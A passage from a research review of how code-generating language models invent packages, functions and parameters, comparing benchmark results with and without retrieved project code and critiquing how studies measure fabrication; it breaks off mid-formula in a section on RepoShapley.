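*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin et al., 2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. The study phrased each of 13 tasks seven ways and repeated each prompt five times, giving 455 answers per model and language. The share of answers with an invented package ranged from 0.22% (one answer) to 46.15%. Many of the tasks were obscure, and some asked for things that don't exist, such as a table in "StrombergDB", so the high figures don't apply to everyday questions.

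The study tested both Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron, a version of it that NVIDIA trained further. In Python, Llama invented a package in 25.93% of answers and Nemotron in 4.84%. In JavaScript the rates were 24.40% and 0.22%, and in Rust 18.02% and 0.22%. Further training can apparently reduce the rate more than fivefold without any extra context, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing depends partly on training. But some of the difference could come from Nemotron naming fewer packages, since an answer that names none can't contain an invented one.

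*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports much smaller differences between models. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22.23% of the crates (Rust's equivalent of packages) in that code did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%. Model size also made little difference, with Qwen2.5-Coder at 20.41% with half a billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion.

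A model 64 times larger probably does know more about which crates exist, so the result more likely reflects how the study counted. According to the paper, about 45% of the supposed inventions are real modules that the models treated as crates, most often `thread` and `duration`. The study identified crates partly by looking for names followed by a double colon. But `Duration::from_secs(1)` is correct Rust in any file that has imported `Duration`, so some of these cases may not be errors.

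Other names on the list look like extraction errors. `thashset` and `trefcell` are the standard types `HashSet` and `RefCell` with a stray letter in front. The paper explains `tokentree` and `genericarray` as crate names that lack a hyphen, but `TokenTree` and `GenericArray` are also real Rust types.

If the count includes many such cases, 22% is too high. Including them would also explain why size hardly affects the rate and why retrieval did so little. Adding the five most relevant crates to the prompt, plus a reminder about often misused standard modules, changed three models' rates by −1.9 to +0.3 percentage points. A list of suitable crates wouldn't, and shouldn't, stop a model from writing `Duration`. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rates for Rust ranged from 0.22% to 43.08%, so the choice of model does seem to matter in Rust too.

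### Invented functions and parameters

A model can use a real package but invent the function it calls from it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested six models on three collections of programming tasks that require Python libraries. Depending on the model and the collection, between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used a library feature that did not exist. One response passed a `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a word-counting tool that has no such parameter.

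These rates are higher than those for packages, as one might expect, since a model has to remember many more functions and parameters than package names. But they are less reliable. They include type errors, many of which are misuses of real code. When the team examined 200 failures from each collection by hand, they traced over 30% of those in two collections to tasks that did not specify clearly what kind of input or output was needed. In the third, DS-1000, whose prompts are much longer, that share was only 1.1%. The models tested, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4, are also old.

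The paper's examples of imaginary features also include the parameter `use_line_collection` in the plotting library Matplotlib, which older versions did accept. The model had reproduced a real feature of a different version rather than inventing one from nothing. For each version of a library, *LibEvoBench* (2026) records which functions appear both in the official documentation and in the running software. Researchers can use such a record to check whether a missing function existed in some other version or in none. Telling the model which version is installed could help with an outdated function, but is less likely to help with one that never existed.

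### Requests that name something false

In all of these experiments the model usually chose the name, but users sometimes supply a wrong one, perhaps from a misremembered conversation or another assistant's answer. Krishna and colleagues call the result induced hallucination and found it nearly twice as common as the natural kind, though they tested few such prompts.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied such requests in more detail by writing 270 prompts, most of them impossible to satisfy as worded, and testing 17 open models on them. Some prompts required algorithms that are mathematically impossible, and others required packages, functions or settings that don't exist. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 138.

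How often the models went along depended on what the prompt had made up:

| False name in the prompt | Answers that used it as if real |
|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% |
| Rust crate | 87% |
| C header file | 76% |
| Python module | 63% |
| Go module | 63% |
| Java API | 33% |
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |

When a package name was misspelt, the models mostly recognised the package and corrected the spelling. A well-formed name for a plausible but made-up package had no misspelling to correct. When asked about `dotenv-vault-lite`, a made-up package for loading settings, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of options and a security tip.

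There were only 6 to 20 prompts of each kind, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between made-up and misspelt names is too wide to be an accident. The models could recognise some impossible requests. On requests for impossible algorithms and the like, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but on made-up packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. General knowledge of computer science is enough to reject an algorithm that breaks a theorem, whereas rejecting a package requires knowing that nobody has published it.

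In 19% of the fabricated answers, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The wording of the prompt also seemed to affect how often models fabricated. They did so 64% of the time when the prompt presented the task as routine work for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when it came from someone learning the language. Each task appeared in only one wording, however, so differences between the tasks may account for part of this gap.

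Dasu and colleagues and Churilov both tested DeepSeek V3.2. In Churilov's study, where the model chose JavaScript packages itself, 2.93% of those it mentioned were invented. When Dasu and colleagues named a non-existent JavaScript or Rust package, the model treated it as real in all 22 cases. DeepSeek may have changed the model behind its service during Churilov's run, and the two rates have different units, but neither could explain a difference this large. A low rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when its input contains a false name.

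The user's message is also context, and the model copies names from it much as it would copy `gross_total` from `prices.py`. If a colleague's note wrongly tells the shop's programmer to call `total_with_tax()`, and the programmer pastes the note into the chat, the assistant will probably use that name, and no registry check would catch the mistake.

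## Benchmarks that add project code to the same task

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half of the snippets called third-party libraries, and half called *project-specific APIs*, which the project itself defines. The models had to write the calls from the snippet alone. They hallucinated 12.75% of the third-party calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones, and the larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

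The models were versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder from around 2023, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap should remain, since private names are still missing from training data. Measuring how much project code helps requires giving the same model the same task with and without that code. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow this comparison for recent models.

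### Unit tests with and without the surrounding file

In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) had models write unit tests, small programs that check whether a function works. The 3,642 functions came from public projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. In the basic condition, the prompt contained only the function and its class signature. Another condition added the whole file around the function. The team ran the tests and sorted the failures with an automatic classifier. Its "API hallucination" category covers invented packages, functions and fields, but also calls with the wrong arguments and some outdated APIs.

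The table gives the share of all tests in that category, first without the file and then with it.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43.1% → 30.1% | 48.6% → 33.6% | 52.5% → 44.6% |
| Go | 21.5% → 11.6% | 19.1% → 12.3% | 16.0% → 19.1% |
| Julia | 59.7% → 54.0% | 37.4% → 46.9% | 46.6% → 49.4% |
| Ruby | 49.8% → 32.7% | 23.4% → 38.8% | 53.3% → 65.4% |
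| PHP | 24.5% → 29.7% | 47.1% → 38.1% | 35.1% → 54.0% |

The share fell in eight of the fifteen cases and rose in seven. Averaged over the three models, it fell in Rust and Go, barely changed in Ruby, and rose in Julia and PHP. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that in PHP the extra context gave the models more opportunities to misuse framework APIs.

Some of the increases probably come from the classifier. It gives each test a single label, and in Julia, Ruby and PHP it labels any test with a syntax error as a syntax failure without checking for invented names. GPT-OSS made syntax errors in 48.1% of its PHP tests without the file and 30.7% with it, while its share of API hallucinations rose by about as much. Many of those tests may have contained an invented name in both conditions, but the classifier could count it only when the syntax was correct. The Rust and Go figures are more reliable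 because the classifier checks for undefined names first when a test in those languages doesn't compile.

Syntax errors can't explain the increases in Ruby, since they became no rarer there for those two models. Without the file, 9.2% of GPT-5.2's Ruby tests passed without really running the function they were supposed to test, compared with only 0.6% with the file. Tests like these often use stand-ins for the project's code, so they contain few project names that could be wrong. The drop in such tests could account for at most about half of GPT-5.2's rise. GPT-OSS's Ruby figures with the file appear to cover only 350 functions, about half as many as without it, so the two sets of figures don't cover the same tasks.

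Le Quang and colleagues also split the API hallucinations by type. Combined with the overall shares, their figures for Go imply that adding the file cut invented packages from about 4.4% of all tests to 0.6%, but invented functions and fields only from 13.4% to 12.3%. This is probably because a Go file lists the packages it imports, so the model can copy their names, but doesn't list everything that those packages and the project's other files define.

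In one test written without the file, GPT-5.2 got a field's name wrong. The function under test searches a text for several patterns and returns a `Result`. It fills in the field that holds the matches without naming it, so the model had to guess the name. The test used `res.Occurrences`, but the field is called `occurrences`, with a lowercase "o".

We would expect a nearly constant rate of invented functions if context only hides the model's tendency to invent. But the breakdown doesn't separate functions defined in the added file from those defined elsewhere, so we can't tell whether the model guessed less often, or more accurately, about functions the file didn't define.

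### Functions that have to compile

Giving models more project code seems to help more. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of 2,324 functions from 58 public repositories and had three models from 2026 rewrite them. In one condition, the models got a structured prompt with a description and the function's signature. In another, a retrieval method called RepoCoder added code from the rest of the project.

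Yang and colleagues did not count invented names, but compilers for Go, Java and C++ normally reject code that uses an undefined name. The share of functions that fail to compile is therefore an upper limit on the share that contain an invented name. The table shows how this limit changed when the models received project code.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
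| Go | 37.3% → 4.5% | 31.5% → 15.9% | 18.5% → 14.7% |
| Java | 54.7% → 23.5% | 56.8% → 27.8% | 45.7% → 20.5% |
| C++ | 44.0% → 18.3% | 70.2% → 32.7% | 44.1% → 21.5% |

The upper limit on invented names fell in all nine cases. With retrieved code, at most 4.5% of GPT-5.4's Go functions can have contained a name the compiler didn't recognise, whether retrieval missed the definition or the model didn't use it. Type errors and missing imports also stop a program from compiling, so the actual number of inventions is probably lower in every case, and the fall in compile failures doesn't equal the fall in inventions.

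These figures may be too optimistic for private code because the models may have seen the public repositories in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the task descriptions with the original code in view, so a description could mention a name that the model wasn't supposed to see in the condition without project code. And a model that doesn't know the project's functions can often write the logic itself, whereas Chen and colleagues' snippets left a gap where a call belonged.

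A second comparison in the same benchmark suggests that much of the benefit of project context comes from code outside the current file. When the models wrote a function as part of completing its whole file, the share that passed all tests rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Retrieval from the entire project had raised it more, by 23 and 18 percentage points. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two comparisons use somewhat different sets of functions and completing a file is a different task from writing one function.

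Additional context can also make it harder to get names right. Yang and colleagues had two coding agents write each of the 58 projects, first from a description alone and then with a skeleton of the original project's folders, files and public interfaces. Claude Code's projects built successfully 74.1% of the time without the skeleton and 62.1% with it. For OpenAI's Codex, the share dropped less, from 63.8% to 60.3%. An agent without a skeleton only has to use its own names consistently, while an agent with one has to match names that other people chose. But the projects that did build were more often fully correct, so the share that passed every test rose by 8.6 percentage points for both agents.

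Repository access helped Codex much more than Claude Code. On 150 tasks that each required completing one file, 88.0% of Codex's files compiled, compared with 70.7% for the same model, GPT-5.4, working from the prompt alone. Claude Code's rate was 74.0%, compared with 73.3% for its underlying model. In 20 of its runs, Claude Code produced nothing that Yang and colleagues could evaluate, often because it ran out of time. Some of its other failures were calls to undefined methods, even though it could have looked up what the project defined.

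### When the right name is in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tried to separate missing information from ignored information. They gave their four models the project-specific snippets with four different inputs:

- the snippet alone
- the snippet plus similar code from the project, which a keyword search had selected
- the snippet plus project files in random order
- the snippet plus a list of valid APIs

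The project files helped more than the keyword search, but most projects are too large to include in full. With the list of valid APIs, the models still hallucinated 44% of the calls on average.

If a list always includes the right API, coverage $c$ is 1 in the formula $f = (1-c)\,g + c\,d$, so the fabrication rate $f$ equals the disregard rate $d$. On this reading, $d$ was 44%, and even perfect retrieval would only cut fabrication from about 85% to 44%.

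This reading assumes that the list contained the right API for every snippet and fitted into the models' input without losing entries. It also assumes that the list gave the models enough information to choose, because a function's name doesn't always show what it does. The most doubtful assumption is that every hallucinated call was an invention.

Chen and colleagues' main experiment gives reason to doubt it. They tested six models on 416 calls from 98 public Java projects and reported both the hallucination rate and the share of calls with exactly the right name. For every model and technique, the two figures add up to between 100% and 104%. If choosing a real but unsuitable method didn't count as hallucination, some calls would fall into neither group and the sum would usually be well below 100%. The measure therefore seems to count almost every wrong name as a hallucination, whether or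 not the name exists. In the shop example, a model that picked the real `net_total()` from the list instead of `gross_total()` would count as hallucinating.

Chen and colleagues also developed MARIN, a method that restricts the models to valid names. With MARIN, the models' average hallucination rate was still 12% to 17%, and those remaining errors must mostly be real methods that were wrong for the task. So 44% is better understood as an upper bound on $d$ for small models from around 2023. GPT-5.4's compile rates suggest that $d$ is now much lower, at least for public Go code.

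The main experiment also compares the same calls with and without retrieved code. For calls in the first half of a function, retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate from 69.7% to 55.9%. For calls in the second half, where the model already had more of the function as context, the rate fell from 66.7% to 54.5%. On 109 calls from Huawei's internal projects, the rate for two of the company's models fell from about 85% to about 60%.

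One of the Java examples shows why so many guesses failed. The program must check whether a character in a simulation will react to an event, and the right method is `willReact()`. Java methods that read a value usually have names starting with `get` or `is`. CodeLlama 7B wrote `isReacting()` when given only the unfinished function, and `getReact()` when given retrieved code that didn't include the definition. Both are good guesses under that convention, but neither method exists in the class.

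### CoderEval and a taxonomy made by hand

In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of errors in code for real projects. They used CoderEval, which has 230 tasks from Python repositories, each with a description, the original code and tests. Six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote ten answers per task. The researchers compared the answers with the original code and sorted by hand what they considered hallucinations into types.

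| Conflict with | Share of hallucinations | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 43.53% | what the code should do (36.66%); security, speed and style (6.86%) |
| Public knowledge | 31.91% | APIs (20.41%); specialist background (8.82%); libraries (2.68%) |
| The project | 24.56% | data, settings and other non-code resources (12.36%); dependencies (11.26%); environment (0.94%) |

Dependency conflicts are the closest to the shop example. A project defined `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, and a model called `generate_default_schema()` instead. Fabrications also occur in other rows. One model passed a nonexistent `year` parameter to Python's `timedelta`, which is an API conflict, and another added a folder to a file path so that it pointed to nothing, which is a resource conflict. These groups also include misuses of things that do exist, so fabrications could account for roughly a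 tenth to almost half of all hallucinations. The shares are percentages of hallucinations, not of answers, so they don't measure how often a model invented something.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether project code would help. The models first received only a description and a signature, and then also the ten snippets from the repository that shared the most words with the description. The team removed the original solution and everything after it from the searchable code. The share of answers that passed the tests rose for every model, but only slightly:

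| Model | Without project code | With retrieved snippets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 10.40% | 12.61% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.17% | 5.22% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3.04% | 3.91% |
| CodeGen 350M | 1.30% | 2.61% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.04% | 2.61% |
| PanGu-α 2.6B | 0.04% | 1.74% |

ChatGPT's gain corresponds to about five of the 230 tasks. The team did not sort the new answers by type of hallucination, so the effect on invented names is unknown. It could have been larger than the effect on passing tests, because an answer with the right function name can still fail for another reason, and conflicts with the task were the largest group of hallucinations. In the team's one example of a project conflict, ChatGPT replaced `self.items.popitem()`, which didn't exist in the repository, with the project's own `self.pop()`.

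### The completion benchmarks of 2023

Much of this research builds on three projects from 2023: RepoBench, CrossCodeEval and RepoCoder. In all three, researchers delete a piece of code from a real repository and have a model restore it, with or without code from other files. Because they have the original code, they can score the answers automatically.

The benchmarks differ in how they choose the gaps to be filled and how they supply the project code. RepoBench and CrossCodeEval concentrate on gaps that require knowledge of the wider project. CrossCodeEval uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find statements that depend on another file. It contains 9,928 such gaps in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. Without this selection, many gaps could be filled from the current file alone, and a comparison would underestimate the value of the rest of the project.

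RepoCoder mainly presents a retrieval method, but it also introduces a test collection built from 14 Python repositories, with gaps that range from single lines and API calls to whole function bodies. The method cuts the repository into overlapping windows of 20 lines and searches them for code that resembles the unfinished part. The model then writes a draft, and RepoCoder searches again with the draft as the query. In the shop example, the first draft might contain the invented name `total_with_tax(order)`. The second search could still find `prices.py`, because the real name also contains "total" and the code that adds the tax contains "tax". A wrong guess can therefore help the tool find the right name, provided it doesn't stop at the first draft.

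*Contextual API Completion for Unseen Repositories Using LLMs* (Nashid, Alian and colleagues, 2024) tested a smaller completion, a single call to a function from another file. Its tool, LANCE, follows the import statement to the imported module and adds the signatures of that module's functions to the prompt. On average, LANCE completed 82.6% of the calls correctly. This was 181.54% better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with only the current file, which implies that those models were right about 29% of the time. The improvement is much larger than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, probably because the signatures were almost exactly the missing information and a single call leaves less room for other mistakes. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small test in which only 1 of 17 completions was correct without code from the project.

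### Which scores track fabrication

Most of these benchmarks measure how often the code is right, and an improvement in that rate can hide any change in fabrication. In another made-up example from the shop, a benchmark removes the line `return gross_total(order)` and a model has to restore it. The project also has a `net_total()` function, which leaves out the tax. The table shows how common measures would score five possible answers.

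| Answer | Exact match | Tests | Uses the right function | Unresolved names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = gross_total(order); return total` | no | pass | yes | 0 |
| `return total_with_tax(order)` | no | fail | no | 1 |
| `return net_total(order)` | no | fail | no | 0 |
| `return order.price * 1.2` | no | pass | no | 0 |
| `return gross_total(order) if order.items else empty_total()` | no | pass | yes | 1 |

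*Exact match*, the share of answers identical to the original, counts all five as equally wrong, although only the second and the last contain an invented name. CrossCodeEval relies on text comparisons like this one. Yang and colleagues object that such scores penalise correct alternatives and give little evidence of whether code fits its project.

Any answer that works will pass the tests, but tests miss fabrications in code they don't run. The last answer passes unless a test includes an empty order. Pass rates and fabrication can also rise together. When Le Quang and colleagues added the file, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's PHP tests without any error rose from 26.6% to 31.0%, while its share of API hallucinations rose from 24.5% to 29.7%. Both increased because other kinds of failure became rarer. A benchmark that reported only the share of error-free tests would have shown that context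 helped but missed the increase in hallucinations.

*Identifier match* comes closer, because it checks only whether the model used the right names. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, retrieval raised it from about 33% to 46%. *Dependency recall* applies the idea to longer code by measuring how many of the project's functions and classes in the original code also appear in the answer. It requires a record of each task's dependencies, which some benchmarks include. Both measures penalize the answers in the table's third and fourth rows, which don't use `gross_total()` but don't invent anything either. Dependency recall also gives the last answer full marks, because an extra invented name doesn't lower the score.

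The most direct way to measure fabrication is to count *unresolved names*, which have no definition in the project or its installed packages. In Go or Java, the compiler finds most of them. In Python, an object can gain attributes while a program runs, so a tool that only reads the code often can't tell whether a name is valid. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools detected between 14% and 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A comparison of results with and without project code could therefore miss most of the inventions in both conditions if it relied on these tools.

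Even a perfect count of invented names can mislead if it is reported per answer. Zhang and colleagues note that models without project code tend to write self-contained functions instead of calling the project's own. The table's fourth answer does this by multiplying the price by 1.2, and it has no unresolved names because it never uses `prices.py`. If the model then receives half of the project and starts calling the project's functions, invented names per answer may rise even as each call becomes more reliable. A benchmark would have to report both the number of attempted calls to the project and the invented names per attempted call to distinguish a change in how often the model calls the project from a change in how reliable those calls are.

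## Experiments on what is retrieved and how well

Retrieved project code can supply a missing name only if it contains that name. The searches in the benchmarks above often return code that doesn't, and most of those benchmarks don't record how often. Other experiments vary the search query, what the tool returns, how often the result is right, and whether a fixed program or the model does the searching.

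### Searching with a wrong guess

A retrieval tool has to look for a name that the model doesn't know yet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, use the model's first draft as the query. Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, do the same, but look for signatures instead of similar code. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It indexes the project in advance. Each function gets an entry with its name, parameters, types and description, which the tool stores as an embedding. Classes and attributes get shorter entries.
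2. The language model completes the code from the current file alone.
3. The tool embeds each line of this first attempt and finds the index entries closest to it.
4. It adds up to 20 of these entries to the prompt as comments, and the model tries again. The last two steps can repeat.

In the paper's example, a programmer is writing a function called `search`, which should return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The unfinished code fetches documents with `ds.find_by_keyword(keyword)`, and the model sorts them by `x.score`, an attribute that doesn't exist. If the tool uses the unfinished code as its search query, it finds `find_by_keyword`, which doesn't help, and the model writes `x.score` again. If it uses the model's attempt as the query, it finds `relevance(document, keyword)` in another file, and the model then sorts by `relevance(keyword, doc)`.

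Eghbali and Pradel mark this last version as correct, but its two arguments are in the wrong order. Both are text, so Python wouldn't raise a type error. This is probably a slip in the illustration, but it shows that a misuse can remain after the invented name is gone.

The researchers tested the tool on calls to project functions in 11 public Python projects. The table gives the share of calls that matched the original exactly, including the arguments. The last column shows how many missing or wrong API uses had the right entry in the prompt by the final round, based on a sample of 20 tasks per model that the researchers checked by hand.

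| Model | Current file only | Search with unfinished code | Search with the guess | Right entry in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 5 of 18 |
| CodeGen | 7.1% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 6 of 17 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 8.3% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 6 of 15 |
| StarCoder+ | 5.7% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 3 of 17 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers left out every gap that a model could already fill perfectly. They also counted the best of several completions, so extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

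Across the four models, the right entry reached the prompt for only 20 of 67 faulty uses (30%). Searching with the unfinished code had already found 16 of those, so searching with the model's first attempt added only four. According to Eghbali and Pradel, the search mostly failed because the first attempt had too little in common with the right code. This happens when the model misunderstands the task.

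Better coverage might not have been enough either. For CodeGen 2.5, retrieval supplied the right entry for 40% of the faulty uses in the sample, but exact matches rose by only five percentage points. These figures come from different sets of tasks, and an exact match requires more than the right name, so they don't show how often the model ignored a correct entry. But they are consistent with many cases in which the model had the signature and still wrote something else.

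The paper's other experiment comes closer to measuring fabrication than exact match, which measures only success. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote tests for 12 JavaScript packages, and the researchers counted crashes with messages such as "is not a function", which typically come from calling APIs that don't exist. The existing test generator already retried after an error. Adding signatures that the tool found using the failed test raised the number of repaired tests by 63%. Even so, only 26.8% of the 622 retries with such signatures produced a test without these errors.

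### Common and rare APIs

*De-Hallucinator* tests retrieval and the use of retrieved results together. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a benchmark that can test them separately. It has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Each prompt contains the imports and a comment describing the call, and stops just before the call. An answer is valid if it calls a suitable API with arguments that fit the API's signature.

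The researchers also counted how often each API's name occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Common APIs occur more than 100 times and rare ones at most 10 times. Without documentation, the models produced these shares of valid calls:

| Model | Common | In between | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
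| StarCoder2 15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

We would expect this pattern from Kalai and colleagues' bound. Model size made little difference for common APIs but a large difference for rare ones, presumably because larger models remember more of what they saw only a few times. The shop's `gross_total()` would be even rarer. It might also be harder to guess than the APIs in CloudAPIBench, where the comments paraphrase the official documentation and sometimes almost spell out the name. For example, the comment for `send_dtmf_tones` is "Send DTMF tones to the current call".

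Only some invalid calls are fabrications. Of GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare APIs, 53% named an API that doesn't exist, 34% got the arguments of the right API wrong, and 13% used a real API that was wrong for the task. So GPT-4o invented an API in about a third of all its calls to rare APIs. If every mistake in the arguments was an invented parameter, which is unlikely, the fabrication rate would be 53% of all those calls.

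### Signatures, similar code or whole files

Jain and colleagues next gave StarCoder2-3B only the correct document for each task and varied how much of it the model received. The scores are averages over all 622 tasks.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name of the API | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification (name and arguments) | 53 | 86.82% |
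| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The function name alone helped surprisingly little. It kept the assistant from inventing functions, but not from inventing or omitting arguments, and nearly half of the calls were still invalid. The list of arguments accounted for most of the improvement. Full documentation used 13 times as many tokens as the specification and added two percentage points.

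Because the specification was always present, coverage is complete, and the 13% of calls that remained invalid are an upper limit on the disregard rate $d$. That figure is far below the 44% in Chen and colleagues' Huawei experiment, where small models got a list of valid APIs. Choosing from a list is harder than using a single entry that is always right, and the Huawei measure also counted real but unsuitable functions. When a retrieval tool returns 20 signatures, as *De-Hallucinator* does, the model's task is more like the Huawei one.

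Retrieval can supply a function's signature, which shows how to write a call, or similar code from elsewhere in the project, which shows how someone has used the function. Eghbali and Pradel argue that the similar code RepoCoder retrieves helps only if the project has already used the function in a similar way. Their tool also covers functions that nobody has called yet. But neither their paper nor the RepoCoder paper compares signatures with similar code.

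Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an indirect comparison in *Better Call Grep*. They used several retrieval methods to give DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp up to ten passages of project code per task on the Python and Java parts of CrossCodeEval. The table shows how often all the names in a completion matched those in the original.

| Retrieval method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.74% | 30.95% |
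| Graph of the code (GraphCoder) | 27.54% | 34.27% |
| Similar code, by keyword | 33.47% | 39.46% |
| Similar code plus imported code (RepoFuse) | 36.25% | 50.35% |
| Retriever trained on the model's results (RLCoder) | 47.32% | 51.24% |
| Text searches that the model writes | 48.33% | 52.17% |

RepoFuse combines similar code with material from the files that the current file imports, which is where definitions are likely to be. This raised the score by 3 percentage points in Python and 11 in Java compared with using similar code alone. RepoFuse also ranks its results differently, so the added definitions may not account for all of the gain. These scores, too, measure success rather than fabrication.

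The evidence on whole files, from the Huawei experiment and Le Quang and colleagues' tests, is mixed. A whole file is useful if it contains the definition, but a signature gives the model much the same information in much less space. Signatures help most, relative to their length, with making a call valid. Examples of use may matter more for choosing the right function, but CloudAPIBench can't test this because its comments already describe the function.

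### When the retrieved document is wrong

Real retrieval tools make mistakes, so Jain and colleagues also built one that returned the right document only half of the time. StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls to rare APIs still rose from 11.61% to 46.07%, but its rate for common APIs fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. For common APIs, the tool had to return the right document more than 80% of the time to match the model without retrieval.

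The model already knew most common APIs, so a right document added little and a wrong one could mislead it. It knew little about rare APIs, so a wrong document could do little harm. Without any document, 84% of its calls to common APIs and 12% of its calls to rare ones were valid. Assuming a right document raised both rates to about 87%, a rough calculation puts the rates with a wrong document at about 48% for common APIs and 5% for rare ones.

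GPT-4o was affected even more. With the same half-right documents, it scored 54.63% on common APIs, 53.33% on those in between and 47.94% on rare ones. These scores are all close to 50%, as expected if the model follows the document whether or not it is right. It may have done so because the prompt instructed it to use the information as reference.

These falls show that models can do worse with a wrong document than with none, but they aren't evidence that models invent more. A model that follows the wrong document usually calls an API that exists, though sometimes on an object that doesn't offer it. The paper doesn't categorize the errors that models made with documents in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a wrong document makes them invent more names.

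One answer is to retrieve only when the model seems to need help. Jain and colleagues let the model write a first call and then apply two checks:

- Is the name in the index of existing APIs? If not, the model has invented it, and the tool retrieves a document.
- How sure was the model? The tool takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token of the name, and retrieves a document if this is below 0.8.

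In the shop example, `total_with_tax` would fail the first check. A call to the real but unsuitable `net_total()` would pass it, and only the second check could catch the mistake. The second check relies on the model spreading its probability over several names when it lacks the information to pick the right one. The researchers found that this happens, with low probabilities accompanying invalid calls across the models for which they measured them. This is more evidence, this time from code, that models have some information about which names are uncertain.

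For GPT-4o, with documents that were still right only half of the time, the two checks together had this effect:

| Documents | Valid calls, common APIs | Valid calls, rare APIs | Valid calls, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Always | 54.63% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| When a check fails | 94.15% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

The checks triggered retrieval for 3% of common APIs and 51% of rare ones. They avoided nearly all the harm. However, 45% of calls to rare APIs remained invalid because half of the documents were still wrong and some mistakes passed both checks.

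### Learning when to search and what to keep

Every task in CloudAPIBench depends on an API that the prompt doesn't define, but ordinary code completion often doesn't need other files. In *Repoformer*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) had four models complete the same 455 functions with and without retrieved code. For StarCoder, retrieval turned 53 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, and left the other 386 results unchanged. When the models completed single API calls, retrieval helped in about a fifth of cases and did harm about as often.

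Wu and colleagues trained models to predict when retrieval would help. They removed passages from public code and had a model restore each one twice, once with retrieved code and once without. If retrieval brought the result closer to the original, the passage became an example of when to search. The trained model, Repoformer, reads the code around a gap and outputs a special token to trigger retrieval. In about 80% of the cases where it skipped retrieval, retrieval wouldn't have improved the result.

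Repoformer beat models of the same size that always retrieved code, mostly because of its extra training. In one comparison, the small version scored 69.97 for similarity to the original code when it chose whether to retrieve, and 69.95 when it always retrieved. The model without the extra training scored 63.73 when it always retrieved. Choosing whether to retrieve saved time, but the extra training had already taught Repoformer to cope with irrelevant code.

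A search can also return a mixture of useful and harmful code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, tested each retrieved passage by measuring whether it made the correct code more probable to the model. Of the ten passages that a standard search returned per task, only 15% clearly helped on average, and 5.6% did harm. The harmful ones were spread over a fifth of the tasks. (Outdated code can be harmful in this way, as Weng and colleagues show in experiments of their own.)

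Removing the harmful passages raised exact matches from 47.27% to 49.96%. Identifying those passages required knowing the correct answer, so Li and colleagues trained a model, CodeFilter, to predict which passages would help. CodeFilter improved exact matches by about 3% on average and cut the retrieved code by more than 80%. On tasks with at least one harmful passage, the improvement exceeded 10%.

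CodeFilter judges each passage separately. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, point out that some passages are useful only together, such as a declaration and the code that implements it. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the credit for a joint result among the participants. For passage $i$ in a set $D$ of $K$ retrieved passages, it is

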